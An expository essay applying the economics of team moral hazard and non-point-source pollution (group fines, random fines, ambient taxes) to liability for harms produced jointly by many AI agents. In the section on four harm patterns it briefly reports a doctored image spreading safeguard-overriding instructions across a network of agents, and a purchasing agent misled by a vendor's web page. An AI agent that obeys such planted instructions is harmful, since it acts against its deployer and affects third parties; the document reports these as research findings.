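# Assigning responsibility for harms that emerge only from many AI agents acting together

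## What makes a harm the joint product of many AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting with its tools and observing the result. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from single prompts and fixed workflows by this loop. Businesses use agents to order supplies, answer customers and write code. An agent's deployer is the person or company that runs it and would pay a penalty for what it does.

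A harm is joint when it results from several agents' actions together and no single agent's action would have produced it. For example, several agents may each send a shared booking service a tolerable number of requests and together bring it down. Many harms that involve agents have only one deployer, and a company that owns all the agents can at least repair the whole system. But when agents from several organisations share a platform or meet on the open internet, failures can arise that, as Reid and colleagues put it, "no single organisation's controls can reach".

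Two ideas from economics explain why such harms persist. The first is the externality, a harm that falls on people outside the arrangement that produced it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manufacturer's purchasing agent that orders the wrong goods because of a vendor's web page. The order affects rival sellers, and perhaps the safety of workers who use the goods, though neither group had a say in authorizing the agent. A deployer that bears none of this harm has little financial reason to prevent it.

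Caution is whatever a deployer spends to make its agent less likely to add to a joint harm, such as spending on testing, monitoring and rate limits (caps on how often an agent may act). It is usually a hidden action, a choice that a regulator or court cannot observe. For example, an outsider may learn that a company has a monitoring team, but not how closely the team reads its alerts.

### Unobserved and inseparable contributions

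People often say that nobody knows who caused a joint harm, and they can mean two different things by it.

People who call a harm the joint product of many agents may mean that evidence of what each agent did is missing. If ten agents flood a server that keeps no log of senders, each agent still sent a definite number of requests, which a log would have recorded.

Calling a harm a joint product may also mean that it lies in the combination of the agents' actions. Suppose that two agents' actions do $10,000 of damage if both occur and none if only one does. Removing either action would have prevented all the damage, so each accounts for the full $10,000, and the two figures add up to twice the loss. A court may split the damages equally or nine to one, but even a complete log of both actions does not determine the split. A record of *x* and *y* is enough to divide a harm equal to *x* + *y*,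 but if the harm equals *x* times *y*, the record gives only the total.

The difference matters for policy because better logging helps only with missing evidence. A record that links decisions to actions cannot divide the harm from an interaction among the agents involved. Some liability rules also work without such a record, such as the ambient tax, which charges every suspected contributor according to the total harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore overstates the record's role in describing it as "the precondition for any liability rule to work".

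Another problem is identifying which human is responsible for the agents' actions, however many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls this the "thin" identity problem. Solving it produces a list of deployers but does not show what each of them contributed to the harm.

### Four patterns

In the simplest pattern, many small contributions add up to a harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After every rewrite, the model answered the same ten factual questions about the article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though no single rewrite ruined the article. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the size of the drop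 is weak evidence about current models, but the way small losses accumulate does not depend on the model. Records would help a good deal in such a case, because someone with all eight versions could measure the loss at each step, as the experimenters did.

In the threshold pattern, no harm occurs until the agents' combined contributions pass a limit. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), a paper on how agents can check one another, AI agents direct factories that dump portions of a pollutant into lakes, and the fish die if too many portions reach the same lake. Suppose a lake can absorb three portions and a fourth kills the fish. If four agents send one portion each, the fish die, and any one of the four could have prevented it. If a fifth agent also sends one, no agent could have prevented the deaths alone, because the other four portions are enough to kill the fish.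 Everyone may know exactly who dumped what and still have no way to divide responsibility for the deaths.

Copies of one model can also go wrong together without any contact between them. In the purchasing case, the agent placed forty bad orders before anyone looked, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one. If thirty manufacturers used agents running on the same model, and all the agents misread the same page in the same week, their combined orders could empty the warehouse of a supplier able to fill any one company's orders. Thirty independent clerks would be unlikely to make the same mistake together. Hammond and colleagues expect such correlated failures because few companies can afford to build leading models, so many agents run on the same few. They also cite an experiment by Gu and others in which one doctored image spread instructions that override a model's safeguards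 through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network ten times larger took just a few more steps. Correlated failures complicate any penalty on deployers, because the model's maker may be partly at fault.

The remaining pattern is interaction, where each agent's behaviour is harmless alone but causes harm when combined with another's. In a second experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, with instructions to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, with instructions to pull over to the left. The two blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without this training. Neither model broke the rules it had learned, and each would presumably have cleared the road with a partner trained on the same rules. When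 agents keep reacting to each other, an interaction becomes a feedback loop, and the best-known case comes from the stock market.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when investors were already worried about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

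High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. These firms rarely hold large positions for long, and they soon began reselling the contracts to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report by the two US market regulators, which describes a "hot potato" effect, with the same positions passing rapidly back and forth. This raised the trading volume. According to CNN's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the selling program responded to the higher volume by placing more sell orders.

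The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Meanwhile, the Dow Jones index had dropped nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value was temporarily lost. The damage also reached people who had no part in the loop. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier.

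Bart Chilton, a member of the US futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Research on the trading records supports him. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency algorithms worsened the crash but did not cause it. They found that the algorithms raced ahead of slower traders to take the last orders available at each price, which speeds up a fall already under way. In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the algorithms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell on May 6. It was much the same as on the three days before, so an investigator looking for misconduct would have found little unusual. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose that a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across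 markets also contributed, though they call their evidence suggestive.

Few joint harms will ever be better documented than this crash. The researchers had the account behind every E-mini trade, the time to the second and the order of trades within each second, so they could establish what each group of traders did. But they could not determine what percentage of the crash was due to each group, because the selling program and the resales that fed it depended on each other for their effects.

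### Why penalties for one wrongdoer stall

When a single party causes a harm, a court typically asks whether the defendant took too little care and whether this caused the damage. If so, it makes the defendant pay for the damage. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this approach to AI agents under US law. A company that delegates work to an agent may be liable for choosing it carelessly or supervising it badly, and in some relationships for the agent's acts even if the company was not at fault. Liability also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay for all the damage its agent does will keep spending on precautions as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm.

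Fault is hard to prove when a harm is joint. The care each party took is hidden, and in a case like that of the ambulance, nobody may have been careless. Causation is no easier to prove. Under the usual test, a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened without them. None of the five polluters at the lake meets this test, but if there were only four, each would count as a cause of the entire loss. Courts have developed special doctrines for such cases, but after establishing causation they still have to decide how much each defendant should pay.

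Hammond and colleagues, who discuss the problem only briefly, point out that it is often unclear who is liable for harm caused by even one agent. Its developer and user may neither have intended the harm nor had reason to expect it, and there are few court decisions to go by. If that were settled, a court would still have to allocate responsibility among several agents. They think existing law could help with this, and they name joint and several liability, under which the victim may recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers. How this rule affects each deployer's caution is a separate question.

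The other passage, under the heading "Accountability Diffusion", compares groups of AI systems with groups of people in which each bystander leaves it to the others to act. It says the comparison gets harder when a result emerges from the group and is difficult or even impossible to attribute to any one agent. The passage calls for mechanisms that divide credit and blame among AI systems and encourage them to cooperate in reducing the harm, but it does not propose one. These two aims can conflict, because the division of blame that seems fair after a harm may not be the one that makes deployers careful beforehand.

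*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that the law holds a firm liable as a single entity without having to sort out which employee did what. It suggests similar legal structures for collectives of agents. But a firm has assets, managers and a contract with each employee. Five competitors whose agents happen to meet on a platform share none of these, so someone would first have to create the entity that is to pay.

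The closest well-studied parallel is what economists call non-point-source pollution, such as fertilizer running off many farms into a river. An inspector can measure the pollution downstream but cannot trace it to particular fields. Xepapadeas (2011), in *The Economics of Non-Point-Source Pollution*, explains that hidden emissions and chance effects make the ordinary instruments, such as a tax on each polluter's emissions, very difficult to use. Economists have therefore developed alternatives, some of which rely only on the downstream measurement. Similarly, a regulator of AI agents can often see the total harm and list the agents that may have contributed, but cannot see what each one did. The parallel is weaker where agents interact, because fertilizer from two farms largely adds up, whereas two driving agents can be harmless apart and dangerous together. A deployer can also copy an agent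 or shut it down in moments, while farms stay where they are.

### Five deployers on one service

A small numerical example lets us compare the rules for dealing with joint harm. Five companies each run an agent on a shared service, and the agents' combined activity causes outages that hurt the service's customers. Each company chooses a level of caution *a*, which costs it *a*²/2. The total harm is 100 minus twice the sum of the five caution levels. Costs and harm are in thousands of dollars.

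Society bears both the harm and the cost of preventing it:

total cost = 100 − 2(*a*₁ + … + *a*₅) + (*a*₁² + … + *a*₅²)/2

A little more caution by any deployer reduces the harm at a rate of 2 and raises that deployer's costs at a rate of *a*, so more caution is worthwhile only while *a* is below 2. If all five deployers choose the same level of caution, the results are as follows.

| Caution of each deployer | Harm | Cost of caution, all five | Total cost |
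|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 | 22.5 | 92.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The best level of caution is therefore 2 for each deployer, which leaves a harm of 80 and a total cost of 90, compared with 100 without any caution. Eliminating the harm would cost 250, far more than the harm itself.

Without a penalty, no deployer has a reason to choose two units of caution, because they cost the deployer $2,000 and save the customers $4,000, and the deployer receives none of that saving. A regulator cannot simply order that level of caution, because it can observe only the total harm. If the harm comes to 84 instead of 80, the regulator can work out that two units of caution are missing, but it cannot tell whether one deployer took no caution or all five cut back to 1.6 units.

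## Why does splitting the bill fail, and would fining the whole group work?

When nobody can tell how much each deployer contributed to a joint harm, the obvious rule is to divide the damage equally. In the five-deployer example, each company would pay a fifth of the customers' losses from the outages. The customers would recover their whole loss, and the regulator would need to know only the total harm and the names of the five companies.

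Splitting the bill equally fails because it gives each deployer too little reason to be careful. An extra unit of caution prevents $2,000 of harm, but the deployer that pays for it lowers its own share of the bill by only $400, while the other four save the remaining $1,600. Each deployer stops adding caution once a further unit would cost it more than $400, which happens at 0.4 units. If all five do this, the harm is $96,000, and the cost of caution brings the total cost to society to $96,400. The best level of caution would have reduced the harm to $80,000 and the total cost from $100,000 to $90,000, so the equal split achieves little more than a third of the possible saving.

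The deployers lose too. If every company took 2 units of caution, each would pay $16,000 in damages and $2,000 for caution, or $18,000 in total. With 0.4 units each, it pays $19,280. But a deployer that expects the other four to choose 2 units can cut back to 0.4, save $1,920 on caution and pay only $640 more in damages. It gains $1,280 at the others' expense, which economists call free riding. All five companies have the same incentive, so all five cut back.

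Unequal shares do no better. A deployer that pays a fraction *s* of the damage chooses 2*s* units of caution. The fractions add up to one, so the five deployers take 2 units in total and the harm is 96, however the regulator sets the fractions. Adding more companies to share the bill doesn't help either. With twenty similar deployers, the best level of caution would reduce the harm to 20, but an equal split would still leave it at 96.

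When a group splits a reward, each member's share can be very small. *階層組織の失敗* (鵜野, 2024), a review in Japanese of the economic debate on group incentives, describes a case from the chemical company Du Pont, which in 1988 tied pay in its fibres division to the division's profit. A marketing specialist there planned to trim her advertising budget. If she saved $10,000 and half of it went into bonuses for the division's 20,000 employees, she would receive 25 cents. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that the plan made her check her spending more carefully anyway, so people do not always respond only to the size of their own share.

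### Holmstrom's theorem

No way of dividing the bill solves the problem if the deployers' payments must always add up to exactly the harm done, a condition called budget balance. This holds even if the shares change as the harm grows, or if one deployer pays the first $80,000 and the others pay the rest. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proved this for workers who share what they produce together, and the same argument applies to companies that share the cost of a harm.

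A deployer will choose the efficient level of caution only if it bears all of any extra harm it causes, so its bill must rise by $1 whenever the harm rises by $1. The same applies to all five deployers, so their bills together must rise by $5. But budget balance requires the bills to add up to the total harm, so together they can rise by only $1.

In symbols, let *t*ᵢ(*H*) be deployer *i*'s payment when the harm is *H*, and let *t*ᵢ′ be its slope, the amount by which the payment rises for each extra dollar of harm. The deployer chooses

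*a*ᵢ = 2*t*ᵢ′(*H*)

so the efficient choice of *a*ᵢ = 2 needs a slope of 1 for every deployer. But if *t*₁ + … + *t*₅ = *H*, the five slopes add up to 1. With a single deployer there is no conflict, and with two or more there always is.

This version is incomplete because it assumes that payments change smoothly. A regulator could choose a rule under which somebody's bill jumps as soon as the harm passes 80, where the rule would have no slope. For this reason, Border (2004) calls the slope argument a "fake proof" in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* and works through a proof that covers every rule.

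Border's proof applies to the five deployers as follows. Suppose all five have chosen 2 units of caution, and one of them cuts back by a tenth of a unit. It saves $195, and the harm rises from $80,000 to $80,200. To deter the cut, the deployer's bill must be at least $195 higher when the harm is $80,200. The regulator cannot tell which deployer cut back, so all five bills must be at least $195 higher at that level of harm. The bills must therefore rise by at least $975 in total, but budget balance allows them to rise by only $200. The argument does not depend on the shape of the rule, so it also applies to rules with jumps and kinks.

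The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The regulator observes only the total harm.
- Payments add up to the harm at every level of harm, not just at the level the regulator hopes for.
- Deployers are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff.
- Each deployer decides on its caution separately and can adjust it by small amounts, and small changes in caution have small effects on the harm.
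- The efficient plan requires some caution from everyone.

Uncertainty is not on the list. Free riding occurs even when the harm is perfectly predictable, because the total never shows who held back.

The assumption about small effects does not fit harms with a threshold. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, explains that free riding can disappear when a slight lapse causes a sudden large loss, because each member's choice is then decisive. In the example of the lake that can absorb three portions of pollutant, four factories have one portion each, the fish are worth $100,000, and storing a portion safely costs $10,000. If three factories dump, the fourth will store its portion, because dumping it would kill the fish and leave the factory with a quarter of the damage, or $25,000. An equal split then works, provided the factories can agree on which of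 them will store its portion. If storage costs $30,000, the split fails even though saving the fish would still be worthwhile, because no factory would pay $30,000 to avoid a $25,000 bill.

### Fining everyone when the harm is too high

Holmstrom's remedy is to give up budget balance. When the result is bad, an outside party collects more than the harm or pays out less than the members have earned. In his model of a firm, the workers share the output if it reaches the efficient level, and otherwise the outsider keeps it all. A worker who shirks even slightly therefore loses their whole share.

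For a joint harm, the equivalent is a group fine, a fixed sum that every member pays if the total harm exceeds a target. In the example, the natural target is 80, the harm that remains when all five deployers take 2 units of caution. For now, the fine is the only penalty rather than an addition to damages.

If a deployer expects the other four to choose 2 units of caution and does the same, it spends $2,000 and avoids the fine. If it chooses less, it pays the same fine however far it falls short, so it may as well take no caution. It will therefore choose 2 units as long as the fine is more than $2,000.

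A deployer that expects no caution from the others would need 10 units of caution, which cost $50,000, to bring the harm down from 100 to 80 by itself. If the fine is lower than that, the deployer will take no caution and pay the fine.

| Fine on each deployer | Stable outcomes in which all five choose alike |
|---|---|
| Below $2,000 | No caution |
| $2,000 to $50,000 | 2 units each, or no caution |
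| Above $50,000 | 2 units each |

An outcome is stable here if no deployer can gain by changing only its own level of caution. For a wide range of fines, the same rule can produce either the best result or no caution at all.

Which one occurs depends on what the deployers expect of each other. With a fine of $10,000, a deployer that takes 2 units of caution will spend $12,000 if anyone else fails to comply, compared with $10,000 if it had done nothing. Taking caution is worthwhile only if the chance that all four others comply is at least 20%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to comply for that chance to reach 20%. In a group of fifty with the same costs, each must be about 97% likely to comply. A group fine therefore requires a lot of trust among companies that may have nothing in common except a platform.

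Lopsided outcomes are also possible. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004), an experimental study of pollution penalties, points out that any division of the work that just meets the target can be stable, provided no member's costs exceed what that member would lose by giving up. For instance, at a fine of $10,000, three deployers might take 4, 3 and 3 units while two take none. The harm is still 80, but caution costs 17 instead of 10. Alpízar and colleagues expect identical firms to settle on equal effort because it is the obvious choice, but deployers have no such obvious choice when they differ in size and in what their agents do.

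A regulator could rule out the no-caution outcome by setting the fine above $50,000. The five fines would then total more than $250,000, although the harm never exceeds $100,000. One lopsided outcome would also be worse than having no rule. A single deployer, afraid of the fine, could take all 10 units of caution while the others took none, for a total cost of 130.

The fine alone leaves the customers with $80,000 of losses even when every deployer is careful. To compensate them, the regulator can combine the fine with the equal split, so that each deployer pays a fifth of the damage, plus a fine if the harm exceeds 80. A deployer would gain $1,280 by cutting back, as before, so any fine above that amount can support full caution. But if the fine is $32,000 or less, the deployers may also settle at 0.4 units each and pay both the damages and the fine.

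A deposit has the same effect as a fine if each deployer pays it in advance and gets it back only when the harm stays within the target. The regulator then doesn't have to collect from a company that has run out of money. But as 鵜野 notes about a similar scheme, the members need enough money at the start.

### When luck affects the harm

So far, harm above 80 has been proof that somebody cut back. In practice, a service may also fail because of a busy day or a faulty cable. Suppose luck moves the harm up or down by as much as 10, with every amount in that range equally likely.

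The $10,000 fine no longer supports any caution. If all five deployers take 2 units of caution, the harm now exceeds 80 half the time. A deployer that cuts back to 1 unit saves $1,500 and raises the chance of a fine from 50% to 60%, which costs it $1,000 on average. Every deployer has this reason to cut back, and the only stable outcome is no caution. Rasmusen's chapter explains that with noise, a slight lapse makes the penalty only slightly more likely instead of certain, so free riding returns. The same happens if the members do not know exactly where the threshold lies.

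Raising the fine to $20,000 makes full caution a stable outcome again, because cutting back by a unit now costs $2,000 on average. But the deployers pay the fine half the time even when all five take full caution. The no-caution outcome also remains stable, because when the harm is close to 100, a deployer acting alone would need more than 5 units of caution to improve its chance of escaping the fine.

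Alpízar and colleagues suggest that the regulator could set a less strict target to allow for luck. In this example, if the target is 90 and the fine is $20,000, careful deployers never pay, since bad luck cannot push the harm from 80 to above 90. Each unit of caution lowers the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points, which is worth $2,000 to a deployer whether or not the others are careful. Two units are therefore the best choice even for a deployer that expects no caution from the others.

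| Fine | Target | Effect of luck on the harm | Stable outcomes in which all five choose alike | How often careful deployers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80 | None | 2 units each, or no caution | Never |
| $10,000 | 80 | Up to 10 either way | No caution | – |
| $20,000 | 80 | Up to 10 either way | 2 units each, or no caution | Half the time |
| $20,000 | 90 | Up to 10 either way | 2 units each | Never |

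The last rule works because, on average, it charges each deployer $1 for every $1 by which the expected harm exceeds 80, much as an ambient tax would. This holds only if the target and the fine exactly match the noise. If luck could move the harm by only 5 and the regulator set the target at 85, the no-caution outcome would return. If very bad days were possible, careful deployers would sometimes pay the fine. A regulator therefore needs to know how much the harm varies by chance to design a good group fine, and it may have little data on this for a new kind of agent.

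### Fining one member at random

A group fine takes money out of the group, sometimes from companies that did nothing wrong. In 1991 Xepapadeas proposed a rule that would keep the money in the group. As Alpízar and colleagues describe it, polluters receive a subsidy for reducing pollution. If total pollution still exceeds the target, the regulator picks one polluter at random, whether or not it is at fault, and fines it. The others share the proceeds.

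The difficulty is that a deployer is more likely to receive money than to pay it. With five deployers and a fine of *F*, each has a one-in-five chance of losing *F* and a four-in-five chance of receiving *F*/4. Its average result is

−*F* × 1/5 + (*F*/4) × 4/5 = 0

If the regulator added a lottery to the equal split, each risk-neutral deployer would still choose 0.4 units of caution, whether the lottery was for one dollar or a million.

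Two replies to Xepapadeas made this point. According to Alpízar and colleagues, Kritikos (1993), in *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Information*, and Herriges and his co-authors both found the proposal inconsistent with Holmstrom's theorem because it assumed risk-neutral polluters and kept the budget balanced. Kritikos proposed that the regulator keep the fine. A random fine of $50,000 then costs each deployer $10,000 on average, so for a risk-neutral company it is equivalent to a group fine of $10,000 and can lead to the same two outcomes.

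In *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms* (1992), Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren kept the budget balanced and instead dropped the assumption of risk neutrality, concluding that random fines can work if firms are risk-averse enough. The idea comes from Rasmusen's *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987), which showed that a lottery with an average payoff of zero still punishes anyone who dislikes gambling. If the members are risk-averse enough, or can lose enough money, the threat of the lottery keeps them all at the efficient level.

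The size of the fine needed depends on how risk-averse deployers are. Suppose a company would pay $500 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $100,000. The amount it would pay to avoid a gamble grows roughly with the square of the stakes. If one company is chosen at random to pay a fine of *F*, which the other four share, each company faces about the same risk as in a coin toss for *F*/2. To outweigh the $1,280 that a deployer gains by cutting back, the fine must be about $320,000, four times the harm that remains under full caution.

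Rasmusen found that a harsher lottery needs smaller fines. He compared what he called a "scapegoat" contract, which punishes one member, with a "massacre", in which all members but one pay and the lucky one receives everything. For any given limit on what a member can lose, the massacre is the riskiest lottery possible. He proved that if any balanced rule can achieve efficiency, the massacre can. In the example, four companies would each pay about $80,000 and the fifth would receive $320,000. Rasmusen warned, however, that his model leaves out bad luck. If a careful group sometimes misses the target by chance, its members still suffer heavy losses under the massacre, which may then lose its advantage.

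This solution looks weak for AI deployers. Large companies with many shareholders have little reason to fear a loss of this size. More seriously, the gains and losses in a balanced lottery cancel out, so five deployers that agreed in advance to pool them would face no penalty. Rasmusen also saw that after a bad result but before the draw, every risk-averse member would prefer to cancel the lottery. He suggested making the draw automatic, or even holding it before anyone knows whether the result is bad, because once the members know who would pay, the others have a reason to insist on the fine.

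Even poor evidence about individuals makes much more difference than risk aversion does. Rasmusen noted that observing effort with some error can make a balanced rule efficient for risk-neutral members too. Suppose a deployer that cuts back to 0.4 units leaves traces that raise its chance of selection from 20% to 25%. Its average loss is then a sixteenth of the fine, so a fine of about $21,000 would outweigh the $1,280. An incomplete log of agents' activity could therefore be worth having even if no court would accept it as proof of who caused the harm.

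### Who should receive the money?

Breaking the budget requires somebody outside the group, because members who administered the penalty themselves would be tempted to forgive it. In Rasmusen's textbook example, a team has promised to throw away its whole output if it produces less than 100, and it produces 99. Nobody on the team would want to keep that promise, but an outsider entitled to the money would insist on being paid.

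Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this entitlement gives the outsider a reason to want the group to fail. In the five-deployer example with a $10,000 group fine, the outsider receives nothing when the harm is 80 and $50,000 when it is any higher. The outsider could pay one deployer a little over $8,000 to drop its caution, since that deployer would pay the fine but save $2,000. The outsider would keep nearly $42,000, and more if the fine were larger. Customers would suffer another $4,000 of harm, and the four careful deployers would each be fined for a failure they did not cause.

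Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason why firms mostly supervise workers directly, even though a group penalty would save the cost of supervision. Hiring a second outsider to watch the first would not solve the problem, because the second could take bribes too. Rasmusen pointed out that random fines that stay within the group avoid this danger, because no outsider profits from them.

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied that the right payment scheme removes the collector's incentive to cheat. According to 鵜野, Gaynor proposed three solutions. The members could dismiss the collector after a shortfall, which proves that somebody cheated if luck doesn't affect the outcome. Rival collectors could compete for the job. Or the collector could receive a fixed fee, and so gain nothing from failure.

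Critics answered, as 鵜野 recounts, that workers can rarely dismiss their bosses, and that when luck affects results, a shortfall proves nothing. Members may also be unable to check whether the group met its target. At Du Pont, a union representative asked how employees would know, since managers had some freedom in how they reported profits. The critics also thought a collector on a fixed fee would have little reason to do the job well. Whoever received the leftover money instead, even a charity, would then benefit from the group's failure, as the collector had before.

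Most of these objections are weaker against a public regulator than against a company. Deployers cannot dismiss either one, but a regulator's officials receive fixed salaries, and the fines can go to the general treasury, so no official profits from a larger total. The risk is greater if the agency keeps the fines for its own budget.

The operator of the shared platform would be a worse choice. It measures the outages and can influence them, so it could push the harm over the target without bribing anyone. Paying the surplus to the customers is also risky. If one deployer exercised no caution, customers who lost $84,000 would receive $134,000 in damages and fines, so a customer able to overload the service could profit by doing so.

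## Can every participant be charged for the whole harm?

A group fine is a fixed sum, so its effect depends heavily on where the regulator sets the target. An ambient tax instead grows with the harm. If outages cost the shared service's customers another $1,000, each of the five deployers pays another $1,000, whoever caused the outages.

If each deployer is charged for the whole harm, a unit of caution cuts its own bill by $2,000, instead of $400 under the equal split. Each deployer therefore chooses the efficient 2 units, and the harm falls to $80,000.

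Each deployer pays $80,000, though, so the regulator collects $400,000 for $80,000 of harm. The regulator can subtract a fixed amount from every bill without weakening the deployers' incentives, which depend only on how much their bills change when the harm changes. If deployers pay only for harm above $80,000, they still choose 2 units, so the harm stays at $80,000 and nobody pays anything.

### Segerson's rule

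Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, worked out such a scheme for rivers that several farms may be polluting. The working paper, which became a journal article in 1988, combines a tax with an optional fixed penalty. If *H* is the measured total and *H*₀ the target, polluter *i* pays

*t*ᵢ(*H* − *H*₀) when *H* is at or below the target, and

*t*ᵢ(*H* − *H*₀) + *k*ᵢ when *H* is above it.

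Here *t*ᵢ is the tax rate and *k*ᵢ the fixed penalty. Below the target the payment is negative, so the polluter receives a reward.

A risk-neutral deployer adds caution until the cost of a little more equals the payment it expects to avoid. Without a fixed penalty, the rate that leads it to the efficient level is

*t*ᵢ = (cost of a little more caution) ÷ (expected fall in harm from it)

with both quantities taken at the efficient level. In the example, each is 2 per unit of caution, so the rate is 1. If the regulator uses only the fixed penalty, the condition becomes

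*k*ᵢ = (cost of a little more caution) ÷ (rise in the chance of meeting the target)

When luck moves the harm by up to $10,000 either way, a unit of caution raises that chance by 10 percentage points. The penalty is therefore $2,000 ÷ 0.1 = $20,000, the same amount that worked as a group fine. A smaller penalty can also be combined with a charge per dollar of harm. If the charge is 50 cents per dollar, a $10,000 penalty supplies the rest of the incentive.

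The tax eliminates free riding even though the regulator doesn't observe what each deployer does. If one deployer raises the harm by $1,000, the regulator doesn't know which one did it, but that deployer pays the full $1,000. The others pay it too, which changes nobody's incentives. Because harm in this example is additive, each deployer's best choice is 2 units whatever the other four do, so the tax doesn't require the trust that a group fine does.

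The target determines only who pays whom. In every row of this table, the rate is 1 and all five deployers take 2 units of caution.

| Target | Each deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Pays $80,000 | Collects $400,000 |
| $64,000 | Pays $16,000 | Collects $80,000 |
| $80,000 | Pays nothing | Collects nothing |
| $90,000 | Receives $10,000 | Pays out $50,000 |

With a target of $64,000, the payments exactly compensate the customers, but only when everyone is careful, so this is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem. If the harm rose to $84,000, the regulator would collect $100,000.

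### What the regulator has to know

Segerson listed the information needed to set the rates as a disadvantage of the scheme. The regulator has to estimate what precautions cost, how much damage the pollution does and how each polluter affects the total. For a river, estimating each polluter's effect requires a model of the watershed. Braden and Segerson conceded that needing this much information might make the tax impractical, in a paper for *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), a workshop volume from the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists.

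The five-deployer example avoids most of the burden because it measures harm in dollars, so the right rate is always 1. Suppose instead that the regulator could measure only hours of outage and the damage grew with the square of the hours, so that a two-hour outage did $4,000 of damage and a ten-hour outage did $100,000. The right charge per hour would then depend on how long outages last when everyone takes efficient care, which the regulator cannot work out without knowing the deployers' costs. Hansen (1998), in *A Damage Based Tax Mechanism for Regulation of Non-Point Emissions*, proposed basing the tax on the damage itself, which removes the need to know the polluters' costs and emissions, but the regulator still has to know what an outage costs the customers.

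A charge per hour also gives the wrong incentives when deployers can choose among several precautions. *Ambient taxes when polluters have multiple choices* (Horan, Shortle and Abler, 1998) added this complication to the theory. One precaution might shorten an ordinary outage from two hours to one, saving customers $3,000, and another might shorten the worst outage from ten hours to nine, saving them $19,000. An hourly charge rewards both precautions equally, while a charge on the damage rewards each according to the amount it saves.

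Where damage is hard to value, the regulator could start with a guess and correct it. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) take up the economist William Baumol's suggestion to adjust pollution taxes step by step according to how polluters have responded. The regulator could also hold the tax in reserve. Segerson and Wu (2006) study a policy in which polluters first try to meet a target voluntarily, under threat of the tax if they fail.

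### Bad luck and small contributors

Under the tax, as under a group fine, careful deployers may pay for bad luck. If the target is $80,000 and luck moves the harm up to $10,000 above or below it, each deployer may owe or receive up to $10,000. Segerson suggested keeping an account for each polluter and settling it periodically, so that rewards in good months offset taxes in bad ones. Companies that dislike risk would still object, and a company that has run out of money cannot wait for later rewards.

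A regulator could abolish the rewards and charge only for harm above the target. If luck doesn't affect the harm, this changes nothing as long as the deployers act independently. If luck does affect it, the change weakens the incentive to be careful, because caution saves a deployer nothing on days when the harm would have been below $80,000 anyway. In the example, each company reduces its caution to 1.5 units and the average harm rises to $85,000. The regulator can restore full caution by lowering the target to $70,000, but careful deployers then pay $10,000 each on average.

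If everyone is careful, nobody pays, but only when the harm is predictable. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Pollution Control Policy*, Athanassoglou (2009) designed payments that firms never owe if pollution follows its expected path. When chance affects how pollution builds up in the model, firms generally do pay on average, and the average payment rises as pollution fluctuates more.

Having many contributors causes a different problem. In theory, the incentive doesn't shrink as the group grows. If there were 5,000 deployers and $80 million of harm, a unit of caution would still save a deployer $2,000. But no company could see its own $2,000 in a total that large, and if it regards the total as fixed, the tax is just another overhead cost. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, gives car exhaust as a case where an ambient tax is unlikely to work for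 this reason.

A deployer responds to the effect it believes it has. If it thinks a unit of caution prevents only $500 of harm, it will take half a unit. Cabe and Herriges (1992), in *The regulation of non-point-source pollution under imperfect and asymmetric information*, examined what happens when polluters and the regulator hold different beliefs about how pollution spreads, and when measuring that spread is costly. A regulator could raise the rate to offset deployers' mistaken beliefs, but only if it knew what each deployer believed. Telling deployers what effect they have is probably cheaper, provided the regulator knows the effect and they believe what it tells them.

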